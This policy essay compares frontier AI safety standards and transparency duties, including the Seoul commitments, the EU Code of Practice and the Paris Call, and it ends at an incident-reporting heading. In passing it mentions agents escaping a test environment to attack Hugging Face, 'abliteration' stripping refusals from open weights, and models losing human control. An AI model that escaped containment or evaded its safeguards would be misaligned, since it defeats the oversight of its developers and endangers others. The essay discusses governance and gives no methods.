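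Suppose a popular free chatbot gives confident advice on combining medicines that is dangerously wrong one time in fifty, and most users never find out. Trust is high and use is growing, so the adoption argument gives no reason to intervene. A requirement that worked would probably reduce use, which would be a success by O'Neill's standard. Overtrust of this kind is common at work. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said AI had led them to make mistakes.

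For the chatbot, the useful requirements are a test before release with a stated pass mark, a duty to report and fix harmful errors, and an authority that can order the developer to withdraw the feature. A warning inside the answer would reach more users than a long technical document. A certificate showing only that the developer has a safety process could make matters worse by increasing people's trust in the chatbot without reducing its error rate. The Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues more generally that an audit should affect trust only because it can reveal untrustworthiness as well as trustworthiness. If the chatbot ran on an open-weight model, an order to withdraw would not reach downloaded copies, so protection would depend mostly on the test before release.

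## Safety standards

A test with a stated pass mark is the most demanding kind of safety standard. None of the texts that governments have agreed on since 2023 sets a pass mark for frontier models. These texts consist of principles, codes and procedures, and a developer can comply with most of them without showing that its model is safe.

### What a developer can fail

If a developer worries that its new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, a principle such as "AI should be safe" gives its managers an aim but does not define how much help would be too much. They can therefore accept the principle whatever the model does.

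A code of practice lists what a responsible developer does, for example "test models for severe risks before release". What counts as a breach depends on the wording. A company that ran no tests has clearly broken this code, but one whose staff spent an afternoon asking the model a dozen questions can argue that it complied.

A management standard sets out how a company must organise its work on risk. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published in December 2023. A company that follows it writes an AI policy, gives named people responsibility, assesses the risks of its systems, keeps records, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. A company fails inspection if it can't produce a risk assessment. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so one with complete records can pass even if its model is dangerous.

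A performance standard specifies a result that the model must reach. For the pathogen risk, it might require that skilled biologists try 1,000 times to get working instructions out of the model and fail every time. The model would not meet the standard if even one attempt succeeded, regardless of how good the developer's paperwork was.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing it. If all 1,000 attempts fail, the true success rate is known with 95% confidence only to be below about 3 in 1,000 (roughly three divided by the number of attempts). After release, people making 10,000 similar attempts could still succeed as many as 30 times, and some would try methods that the biologists had not thought of. Whoever writes a performance standard must therefore specify how skilled the testers are, how many attempts they make and what failure rate is tolerable, a choice that science can inform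 but not settle.

### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul agreed on a procedure and left each developer to fill in the details. More organisations joined the original 16 later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory takes five steps:

1. It identifies the severe risks its models could pose, looking at the whole life of a model, including training where appropriate. The commitments contain no list of risks, but most developers have chosen biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and some form of loss of control.
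2. It sets a threshold for each risk, meaning the point at which the danger would be intolerable unless the developer reduced it. It also explains how it chose that point.
3. It tests whether a model has crossed a threshold, and how close the model is if it has not.
4. It applies safeguards. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, filter the answers, restrict who can use the model or protect the weights from thieves.
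5. It goes on developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, it holds the model back.

Developers get most of their freedom from the wording of the second step. According to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, a company's framework sets the thresholds at which risks would be "deemed by it" to be intolerable.

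Many developers define their thresholds by capability because they can test for capabilities. A biology threshold, for example, might be that the model gives someone with a science degree substantial help in making a known pathogen. A developer can still release a model that crosses the threshold, because the release decision depends on the risk that remains after safeguards, which no test measures directly. If a model can plan an attack on a water company and a filter blocks 99% of requests to do so, the developer must decide whether the other 1% is tolerable. That depends on how many people would try, how many would rephrase a blocked request and how well the water company defends itself, all of which the developer can only estimate.

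A signatory can still break its commitment, for example by releasing a model above its biology threshold without the filter its framework requires. Outsiders can detect this only if the developer publishes its test results, and the developer can avoid the breach by rewriting its framework before releasing the model.

Governments meant to narrow this freedom. On the summit's second day, ministers from 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including a common view of when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without safeguards, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The plan had evidently not produced a common framework thirty months later, when the signatories of the Paris Call were still promising to establish one. In November, the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for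 growth* (2026) put the need to define harms and acceptable risks at the top of its list of gaps.

### The Hiroshima code and the EU Code

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct covers more subjects than the Seoul commitments, in less detail. Its 11 actions range from testing and security to labelling AI-generated content, protecting personal data and using AI against climate change and disease. The code calls for developers to test with methods such as red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, but it sets no thresholds and does not specify when a developer should stop. A developer that published nothing about its model's limits would clearly depart from the code, but one that tested superficially could claim that it had taken "appropriate measures". The G7 also left each government to apply the code in its own way. The reporting framework added later gives outsiders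 more to compare, but sets no minimum standard for developers.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is far more specific. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with about 1,000 participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the EU's AI Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Frontier models comfortably exceed that figure. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must still meet its duties under the Act and find another way to show that it does.

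| | Seoul commitments | Hiroshima code | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Severe risks that the developer identifies | A broad list, from weapons and cyberattacks to bias | At least four: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Thresholds | The developer sets them | None | The developer sets them, with a safety margin |
| Duty to hold a model back | Yes, if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough | None | Yes, until the risk is acceptable |
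| Who receives the reasoning | The public, with exceptions for sensitive details | The public, in general terms | The EU's AI Office |

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Pistillo (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, lists the EU Code, a Californian law and a US Senate bill among the frameworks that require developers to assess and reduce this threat. The Hiroshima code includes models that copy themselves in its list of risks, but it does not go as far as these frameworks.

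Signatories of the EU Code divide each risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current level, so that developers decide in advance what would count as a higher risk. They then add a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model's abilities or the model improves after release. If they find the risk unacceptable, they must add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it before going further. This rule applies to development and use as well as sale.

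The developer sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. This requirement matters more than the differences in wording. A developer with a lax threshold risks criticism under the Seoul commitments, but under the EU Code it has to defend the threshold to officials who can demand more evidence and, since August 2026, impose penalties under the Act. These officials can reject a developer's reasoning, but the EU has no threshold of its own for them to apply.

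### The standards clauses of the Paris Call

In the text of the Paris Call published by the Government of the Netherlands, officials, researchers and developers commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards and testing tools. They want the framework to focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that act too independently or against their developers' intentions. The text includes no deadline and does not name anyone to draft the framework.

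The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have "established or recognized", under those authorities' oversight. The words "or recognized" are useful to small states. Sierra Leone, which signed, has no institute that tests frontier models, but its government could recognise the EU Code or an ISO standard instead of writing its own. But where no authority has established or recognised a standard, developers have nothing to comply with. It is also unclear which country's authority counts when a company trains a model in California and sells it in Paris.

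The shutdown promise is more concrete. Older rules focused mainly on release and treated training and internal use lightly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came out of a test environment, so a rule that applied only at release might not have covered them. But a developer with an untested off switch arguably keeps the shutdown promise, and the text does not specify when to use the switch. A performance standard could require that an engineer on duty be able to halt every running copy within ten minutes, and that the developer prove this in unannounced drills.

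The developers merely acknowledge the risk that people will remove the safeguards from open-weight models. They mention "abliteration", which alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. A useful standard would have testers remove the safeguards themselves and judge the model in that state, since anyone who downloads it can do the same. The Commons committee listed the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap.

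### A model near the cyberattack threshold

Suppose a developer sets its cyber threshold at the ability to carry out, without human help, an intrusion that would take a skilled person 40 hours. Halfway through training, a new model can carry out intrusions that would take a skilled person 20 hours.

Whether models are comfortably below a safety threshold depends on how fast they are improving. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported figures from the British institute's letter to the prime minister. The length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. At the older rate, models that could complete 20-hour tasks would progress to 40-hour tasks in eight months. At five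 months per doubling, they would reach more than 100 hours in a year. A developer that reviewed its thresholds once a year could find that its models had passed one between reviews.

Under the Seoul commitments, the developer records that the model is halfway to the 40-hour threshold and keeps testing, but does not yet have to add safeguards. If the finished model reaches 45 hours, the developer must reduce the risk, perhaps by having the model refuse requests to attack real systems, checking the identity of customers who want the strongest cyber features and watching for misuse. The developer then decides whether it has reduced the risk enough. It could also conclude that 40 hours was too cautious, publish a new threshold of 80 hours and release the model unchanged. The commitments do not forbid this, though critics would object.

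Under the Hiroshima code, the developer would do much the same work at both levels. It should assess the danger of cyberattacks, reduce it and publicly describe the model's capabilities on release. Crossing 40 hours has no effect under the code, because that threshold exists only in the developer's own framework, and the company alone decides whether to release the model.

A signatory of the EU Code would have to act sooner. If its safety margin allows for the model's abilities to double after release, as users find better tools and prompts, it must treat a 20-hour model as a 40-hour one and have the safeguards for that tier ready before going further. In its report to the AI Office, it must justify the tier, the margin and the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable, usually with the help of outside evaluators. The company still makes the first decision on all three, and it would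 have more time if it chose a smaller margin. But officials could challenge that choice, and the company could not move the tier to 80 hours without explaining the change to them.

If the developer had also signed the Paris Call, it would need a way to halt the training run itself. It would not yet have a common cyber standard to meet.

If the developer in this example planned to release the weights, customer checks, monitoring and refusals would all stop working, so nearly all the risk would remain. Under the same framework and threshold, the 45-hour model might then be acceptable on the developer's own servers but unacceptable as a download.

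### Who would write the standards

ISO and IEC have the widest membership. National standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, discuss and vote on drafts, so a finished standard has support that no summit text on frontier safety has had since Bletchley. The process commonly takes about three years. If the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow almost 150-fold in that time. ISO and IEC are therefore better placed to write procedures, which go out of date slowly, than thresholds for particular dangers.

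In Europe, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write "harmonised" standards at the Commission's request, and a company that meets one is presumed to comply with the law. The two organisations missed their original 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment. For frontier models, companies can rely on the EU Code until a harmonised standard exists. Companies also supply many of the experts on ISO and European committees, so industry influence is a problem there too.

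Government institutes can move faster, and they have no products to sell. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain's institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities since 2023 by testing frontier models before release. The international network of such bodies, which includes the American, Japanese and Kenyan ones, completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AI Security Institute, 2026). In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026), the British institute's staff note that risks now emerge earlier, during development. They are "not seeking to mandate requirements", but propose working with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards.

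The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. If its staff proposed a standard that a leading developer's next model would fail, the developer could stop sharing its models. The Commons committee named the lack of statutory access to models as a gap. The government has instead offered money, adding another £500 million in the budget to a package that includes testing frontier models and improving cyber defences, according to the Prime Minister's Office. The office has also promised details of new international standards before the Miami summit.

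The most ambitious proposal came from Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind. In a July 2026 essay, he called for an American-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Rubio-Licht, in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), traces the companies' talks to Hassabis's essay and says they began before the alarm of September. Elon Musk suggested that rivals, including three or four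 Chinese companies, test each other's models.

Developers know their own models best and could revise a test within weeks. A joint body could also ease the competitive trap described earlier, since its members would all wait for the same tests. But the members would set their own pass mark, knowing which marks their next models could reach. They might also write rules that they could easily afford to follow but a newcomer could not, or treat open-weight release as a violation because their rivals depend on it. A company whose own model was due to be assessed next would have reason to be lenient with a competitor's.

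FINRA has protections against some of this that a private AI body would lack. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, must approve most of FINRA's rules. A voluntary AI body could lose any member that failed its assessment. Competitors that agree to delay their products also risk breaking competition law unless legislators protect the arrangement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that such a body's effectiveness would depend on design choices people were already making. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs measurement standards, a duty to fix what testers find and clear rules on who is responsible, or it could become "a checkbox exercise".

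Given these weaknesses, it may be better to divide the work. Developers and institutes could design the tests, because that task most needs speed and technical knowledge. Elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable, because the people who would suffer from a cyberattack or a pathogen are not represented on an industry board. An American body could do this for American developers. Foreign governments would want some say before they relied on its results, and China, which prefers to set standards through the United Nations, would probably refuse to rely on them.

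### Are standards premature?

Some critics object that nobody can write a meaningful standard for safety without knowing how to achieve it. The letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) sent to Burnham on 29 November strongly supports this objection. The institute's staff wrote that current safety techniques "have significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

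If that is right, no developer can now guarantee that a future model will act as intended. A standard based on today's techniques might certify unsafe models, and a slow committee might keep requiring those techniques after researchers had found better ones. The letter weakens the case for a general performance standard on safe behaviour. It is much less relevant to narrower standards, such as those on protecting weights from theft or how quickly a developer can halt its models, because engineers already know how to test these.

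The usual reply is that rules about process can come before full understanding. In 1847 the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis sharply reduced deaths in a Vienna maternity clinic by making staff wash their hands in a chlorine solution, before anyone had shown that germs cause disease. Developers could likewise isolate models during tests, keep records of what agents do and rehearse shutdowns without knowing how to build a model that never misbehaves. If a standard had required outsiders to try to break out of OpenAI's test environment before July, they might have found the weakness that the company's agents used.

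OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, takes this approach further by arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in other industries, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The British institute's staff also want new practices urgently, so they evidently do not think standards should wait for the science.

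A developer cannot check its procedures as Semmelweis checked handwashing, by comparing deaths before and after, because the catastrophe it wants to prevent has not yet happened. It may follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. Near misses such as the July escape provide some evidence, but mainly about failures that people notice.

The effect of a process standard therefore depends on what a developer must do when its safety case is unconvincing. The standard adds little protection if the developer may continue after filing the documents. Requiring the developer to wait until it can show that the risk is acceptable could stop the next generation of models, given what the institute's letter says about current techniques. Signatories of the Seoul commitments must hold back a model when they judge its risk too high, but the commitments do not specify what they should do when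 they cannot tell whether it is. The EU Code's safety margin deals with part of that uncertainty, though the developer chooses how large the margin is.

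## Transparency duties

When a developer sets its own risk thresholds and runs its own tests, outsiders cannot tell whether it has kept to those thresholds unless it discloses information. A transparency duty requires the developer to disclose specified information about its models or practices. How much the duty demands depends on what the developer must disclose, to whom, and when, and on whether anyone checks the disclosure.

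A developer's promise of transparency is easier to check if it specifies what the developer will disclose, when and to whom. A developer that promises only to be open about its models' risks could keep that promise with a vague blog post a year after release. If it instead promises to publish, on the day of release, how often testers got the model to write working attack code, and to let a regulator see the test records, it would break the promise by leaving out the figure, publishing it late or getting it wrong.

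### Four audiences

How much detail a developer should disclose depends mostly on who will read it. Suppose a new model is good at finding software flaws, and its testers have found a way to word requests that bypasses its safeguards.

The public has an interest in knowing that a model has a dangerous ability and that its safeguards sometimes fail. But anything the developer publishes also reaches rivals and criminals, so it should not publish the wording that gets past the safeguards. A regulator can read the full test results, demand more and act on what it learns, and it usually has a legal duty to protect commercial secrets. A bank that wants the model to review its code needs to know which mistakes the model makes and what happens to the bank's data, and the developer can require the bank by contract to keep this information secret.

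A government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute can receive the wording itself in confidence, check whether the developer's fix works and warn the people who defend important networks. Unlike a regulator, the institute depends on the developer's goodwill.

### What the main texts require

The OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) code of conduct, launched in February 2025, covers companies more than individual models. Organisations answer 39 questions on subjects that include risk assessment, information security and the labelling of AI-generated content, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The OECD publishes the answers online. It encourages yearly updates, but releasing a new model does not trigger a report. The OECD emphasises that listing a participant is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's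 *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

In the first round, participants had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that followed the OECD's recommendation on AI. This left out Chinese developers. According to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* from the OECD, the second version is also open to companies that use other developers' models, and the OECD will include reports received by 1 September 2026 in its next review.

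The European Union's transparency duties are legally binding and have applied to new general-purpose AI models since August 2025. They require developers to prepare two main documents, each for different readers.

The model documentation form, part of the EU Code of Practice, is confidential. The developer records the model's architecture, size, permitted uses, training method, general types of data source, computing power and energy consumption. The developer gives the relevant parts to the AI Office on request and to businesses that build on the model. It must also keep the form up to date, so customers who join after release should receive a description of the current version.

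The developer must publish the training-content summary by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. It uses a template from the Commission to describe its main datasets and disclose whether it used licensed material, its users' data or text generated by other models. It also names the top 10% of the web domains it collected from, ranked by the amount of content taken. A newspaper could learn that its website was a major source, but not whether a particular article was in the data.

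Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to prepare the confidential documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. They must still publish the summary.

At the New Delhi summit, leading frontier developers and several Indian firms agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings from their data on how people use AI, according to Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* gives the deadline as the next AI summit, now set for Geneva in June 2027. The Indian government wants the data to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026).

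A developer might report that 30% of conversations in Kenya were about schoolwork and 10% about programming. An education ministry could use those figures if other companies counted the same way, but the public accounts of the commitment include no common categories and no official checker. The Partnership on AI has, however, promised to track progress on summit commitments. Usage data also reveals little about severe dangers. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained to Nolan that risks such as loss of control were missing from the official outcome. Developers of open-weight models also cannot count what people do with copies on their own machines.

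The Paris Call comes closest to a duty to disclose risks. In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, developers commit to disclose "model capabilities, limitations, and known risks", but the text does not specify an audience, a date or anyone to check. The commitment works only alongside a duty to test, because covering only "known" risks gives developers an incentive to test less and so have less to disclose.

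All the signatories, including the governments, also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for such material. If one developer reports that its model "rarely" helps with cyberattacks and another reports 15 successes in 500 attempts, nobody can tell which model is safer. A standard format would make the results comparable only if both developers also ran the same test, and the text does not name anyone to design the format or the test.

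### One release, eight documents

The table lists the main documents that a developer about to sell a new frontier model in Europe would have to prepare. In this example, the developer runs the model on its own servers, has signed the Seoul commitments, the EU Code, the New Delhi commitments and the Paris Call, and reports to the OECD.

| Document | Reader | Due | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
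| Hiroshima report | Public | Updated yearly, voluntarily | How the company organises its work on risk |
| Safety framework | Public and AI Office | Before release | Thresholds and planned safeguards |
| Model report under the EU Code | AI Office | By release | Test results and the case for accepting the remaining risk |
| Model documentation form | AI Office on request, business customers | Ready at release | Architecture, size, computing power, energy |
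| Training-content summary | Public | By release | Main datasets and web domains |
| Paris Call disclosure | Not specified | Not specified | Capabilities, limitations and known risks of this model |
| Evaluation findings in a standard format | Public | Not specified | Results that readers can compare |
| Usage data | Public | By the Geneva summit | What people do with the company's models |

The two main overlaps are data sources and severe risks. Data sources appear in both the documentation form and the training-content summary, which covers them in more detail. Severe risks appear in the first three documents, the Paris Call disclosure and the evaluation findings. Usage data overlaps with almost nothing else.

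The five documents on risk would still disclose very different information about the same test result. If the model completed 12 of 40 simulated break-ins to company networks, the developer would use the model report to describe the tests, the safeguards it added and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The standard-format findings would include the score. For the Paris Call, it might be enough to write that the model can carry out some intrusions without help. The safety framework would contain the threshold but not the result. The Hiroshima report might state only that the company tests for cyber risks, without indicating how the model performed.

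Most of the extra work is therefore rewriting. The developer could prepare the model report first and cut it down for the other readers. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* compares the second version of the Hiroshima framework with the EU's instruments and treats them as complementary.

The public might still not see why the developer accepted the risk. Signatories of the EU Code publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Publishing the reasoning in every case, without the sensitive details, would add more to these eight documents than a ninth document would.

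### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements of transparency. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, awarding a point for each item that a company adequately disclosed about its flagship model. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled public information on the other six. Two team members scored each item independently, agreeing in 89% of cases, and every company could respond before the scores became final.

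The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large companies want to avoid a low ranking but gain little from a high one.

| Subject | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% |
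| How much and for what people use the model | 25% |
| Computing power and environmental impact | 26% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |
| Release and updates | 69% |

The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the drop does not prove that companies became that much less open. Only 9 of the 100 indicators were unchanged, 55 were new, and the researchers had made some of the others stricter. These changes could lower scores even if companies were just as open. Still, Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while Amazon lost only 2, so the changes are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Some companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

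The scores partly reflect how much effort companies put into the exercise. On average, companies gained almost ten points after responding to their first scores. The index also covers only public disclosure, so a developer that briefed regulators thoroughly could still score badly.

Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Publishing evidence of risk may help someone sue the company, while high capability scores help sell the model. The capability scores are also hard to check, because only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and no company disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

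Model cards, the documents that developers usually publish alongside a model, do not fill these gaps. According to Wan and colleagues, they generally lack essential information about the model itself. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for disclosing basic facts such as a model's size and architecture. A bank deciding whether to use a model has less need to know its size than whether its safeguards work, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence that theirs do.

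Models with open weights can still lack transparency about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Anyone can download and test these models, which is an advantage over closed ones, but they cannot find out what data the models were trained on. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so full disclosure is possible at least for a publicly funded project.

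The companies in the index chose their flagship models as of May 2025, before the EU's duties applied, so the scores are a baseline for judging the law rather than evidence of its effects. Companies that signed the EU Code scored slightly higher than the others, but they may have been more open to begin with.

### Reports that hide what matters

A common objection to transparency duties is that they produce paperwork that buries the important facts. The first round of Hiroshima reports gives this objection considerable support. Bogen and colleagues analysed 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. A customer could not easily use the reports to compare two companies, because they ranged from 9 to 60 pages and differed in scope. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information on particular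 models, and one took a more model-specific approach.

Most answers were general and hard to verify. Organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. This was partly because many questions amounted to "Does your organization do X?"

A third of the reports relied heavily on links to web pages, which companies can change after submitting their reports. Bogen and colleagues noticed that some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than others and pointed readers to their own published policies, even though they had the resources to answer fully.

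Even experts struggle to find information scattered this way. For the companies that submitted no report to the transparency index, Wan and colleagues searched by hand and also had an AI agent search the same kinds of sources. The agent found relevant information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. It also missed information on an average of 8 indicators and returned irrelevant material, so the researchers still had to check its work. An ordinary customer is likely to overlook more than these specialists did after weeks of searching.

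The remedy is to ask companies for fewer descriptions and more results. Bogen and colleagues recommend minimum expectations for each answer, some quantitative measures, and layered reports with a short summary for general readers and technical annexes for experts. They also want companies to disclose which parts of a report an outsider has audited. Researchers at the University of Tokyo met objections when they proposed scoring or ranking the reports. Bogen and colleagues note that companies may be reluctant to support comparisons that expose gaps in their practices.

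The reports did have some value for the companies that wrote them. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, participants said the process helped them coordinate internally and clarify who was responsible for what. For example, a manager preparing a report might discover that it is unclear who approves risky releases. But this benefit comes from keeping records, and a company can have it without publishing anything.

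The effort required is a more serious objection for small firms. Of the 24 organisations that reported, 18 had at least 250 employees and only three had fewer than ten. Small firms often lacked the staff to complete the report, and those that build on other companies' models did not have the information to answer questions about training data. IT-Online reports that Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, expects the simpler process in the second version to help small and medium-sized firms in particular.

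Company size only partly explains how transparent developers are. AI21 Labs and Writer, both far smaller than Google, were among the three highest scorers in the transparency index, while Microsoft declined to take part. Lawmakers can also design duties to limit the burden on small firms. The EU's heaviest requirements apply only to models trained with enormous computing power, which few small firms can afford, and small companies may list fewer web domains in the training-content summary. Start-ups that build on frontier models read transparency documents more often than they write them, and would benefit if their suppliers had to explain the models properly.

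### Trade secrets and attackers

Developers have a stronger case for secrecy about how they build their models than about what the models do. A rival that learned the exact mix of training data and computing power behind a leading model could avoid months of expensive experiments. IBM disclosed every item on these subjects in the transparency index and remained in business, which shows that disclosure is practicable. But IBM estimated the total cost of its model at $10 million. A frontier model costs far more to develop, so the details of how it was built are worth more to a competitor, and OpenAI could lose more than IBM did by disclosing them.

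Some of the reluctance to disclose is unrelated to competition. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from revealing their training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Fear of being sued is understandable, but it does not make the information a trade secret, and authors whose books were used have a legitimate reason to want to know. Trade secrecy also does not easily explain why many companies publish capability scores but few publish risk results, since neither reveals much about how to build the model.

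Tiered disclosure resolves much of the conflict between transparency and confidentiality. Under the EU's rules, the public learns only a broad range for the amount of training text, while the AI Office can obtain more precise figures. The Seoul commitments similarly let signatories withhold details from the public if publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Signatories should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

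Tiers also help with information that attackers could use. If testers find that a trick makes a model explain how to culture a pathogen, the developer can publicly report that its safeguards failed and how often, give the trick itself only to government specialists, and perhaps release more once it has fixed the weakness. Software companies have long handled security flaws this way. This approach works less well for open-weight models. The developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, so it might never be able to publish the trick safely.

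Security is a weak reason for developers to withhold whether they have protections in place. Eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how they guard a model's weights against theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosure at this level of detail reduces security little or not at all. For example, a developer can reveal that two people must approve any access to the weights without naming them.

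The weakness of tiers is that someone has to decide what belongs in each. The Paris Call signatories promise to publish only "non-sensitive" findings, and a developer could classify an embarrassing result as sensitive. A regulator that sees both versions can object, but only if it has the staff to read them. Countries without a regulator or testing institute would see only the public tier. Sierra Leone has signed the Paris Call, but a developer in California has no obligation to send Sierra Leone's officials a confidential report. The quality of the public documents matters more for such countries than for France or Britain.

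### Models that stay inside the company

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January and never sells it. For the next eight months, thousands of copies write the company's code, run its experiments and help train a successor. In September the developer releases the successor and deletes the original.

Most of the eight documents would never have been due for the January model. Duties triggered by release follow the logic of product safety law, which holds companies responsible for what they put on the market. Release is also a convenient trigger because it is public and has a definite date. Tying duties to release made sense when an unreleased model could do little harm outside the company, but that was no longer true by the time of the Hugging Face attack in July. A thief could also steal the weights of a model the public has never heard of, and an internal model that helps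 build its successor could pass on hidden flaws. The transparency index does not cover such cases because it scores flagship models that companies have already released.

The EU's AI Act covers internal models only partly. Its preamble excludes a developer's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The January model wrote code for a commercial successor, so lawyers could argue over whether this exclusion applies. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for systemic risk, which may happen during training. But the notice contains far less than a full model report, and a company with no plans to sell the model in Europe could argue that it does not have to notify the Commission.

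California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, addresses internal use more directly. The largest frontier developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's emergency services office, by default every three months. In the example, officials should have received two or three summaries covering the January model before the company deleted it, while the public would have received only the general framework.

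In the Paris Call, developers promise to disclose capabilities and known risks. This promise does not mention release, so it arguably covers internal models such as the January model, as their shutdown promise explicitly does. But the disclosure promise has no deadline, so the developer could keep it by describing the model in September, after deleting it. The governments that signed also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which matter most for internal models because employees may be the only people who know what such a model has done.

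A better trigger would have to come before release. Computing power is easy to measure, but a developer can make a model much more capable after training without using much more of it. A capability threshold tracks the danger more closely, though the developer's own tests determine when the model has crossed it. The start of large-scale internal use is harder to date, since a company may begin with ten engineers and gradually extend access to everyone. A quarterly report avoids the need to identify the right moment and does not alert competitors to a new model, but three months is a long time when capabilities are improving quickly. A rule would cover more cases if it required both a confidential quarterly report and an immediate one when a model crosses a capability threshold or gains the ability to act outside the company's own network.

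The argument for trade secrecy is strongest for unreleased models, because their existence may itself be valuable information. That is a reason to send the report to officials in confidence, but not to withhold it, since nobody outside the company can test an unreleased model or know to ask about it.

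## Incident reporting

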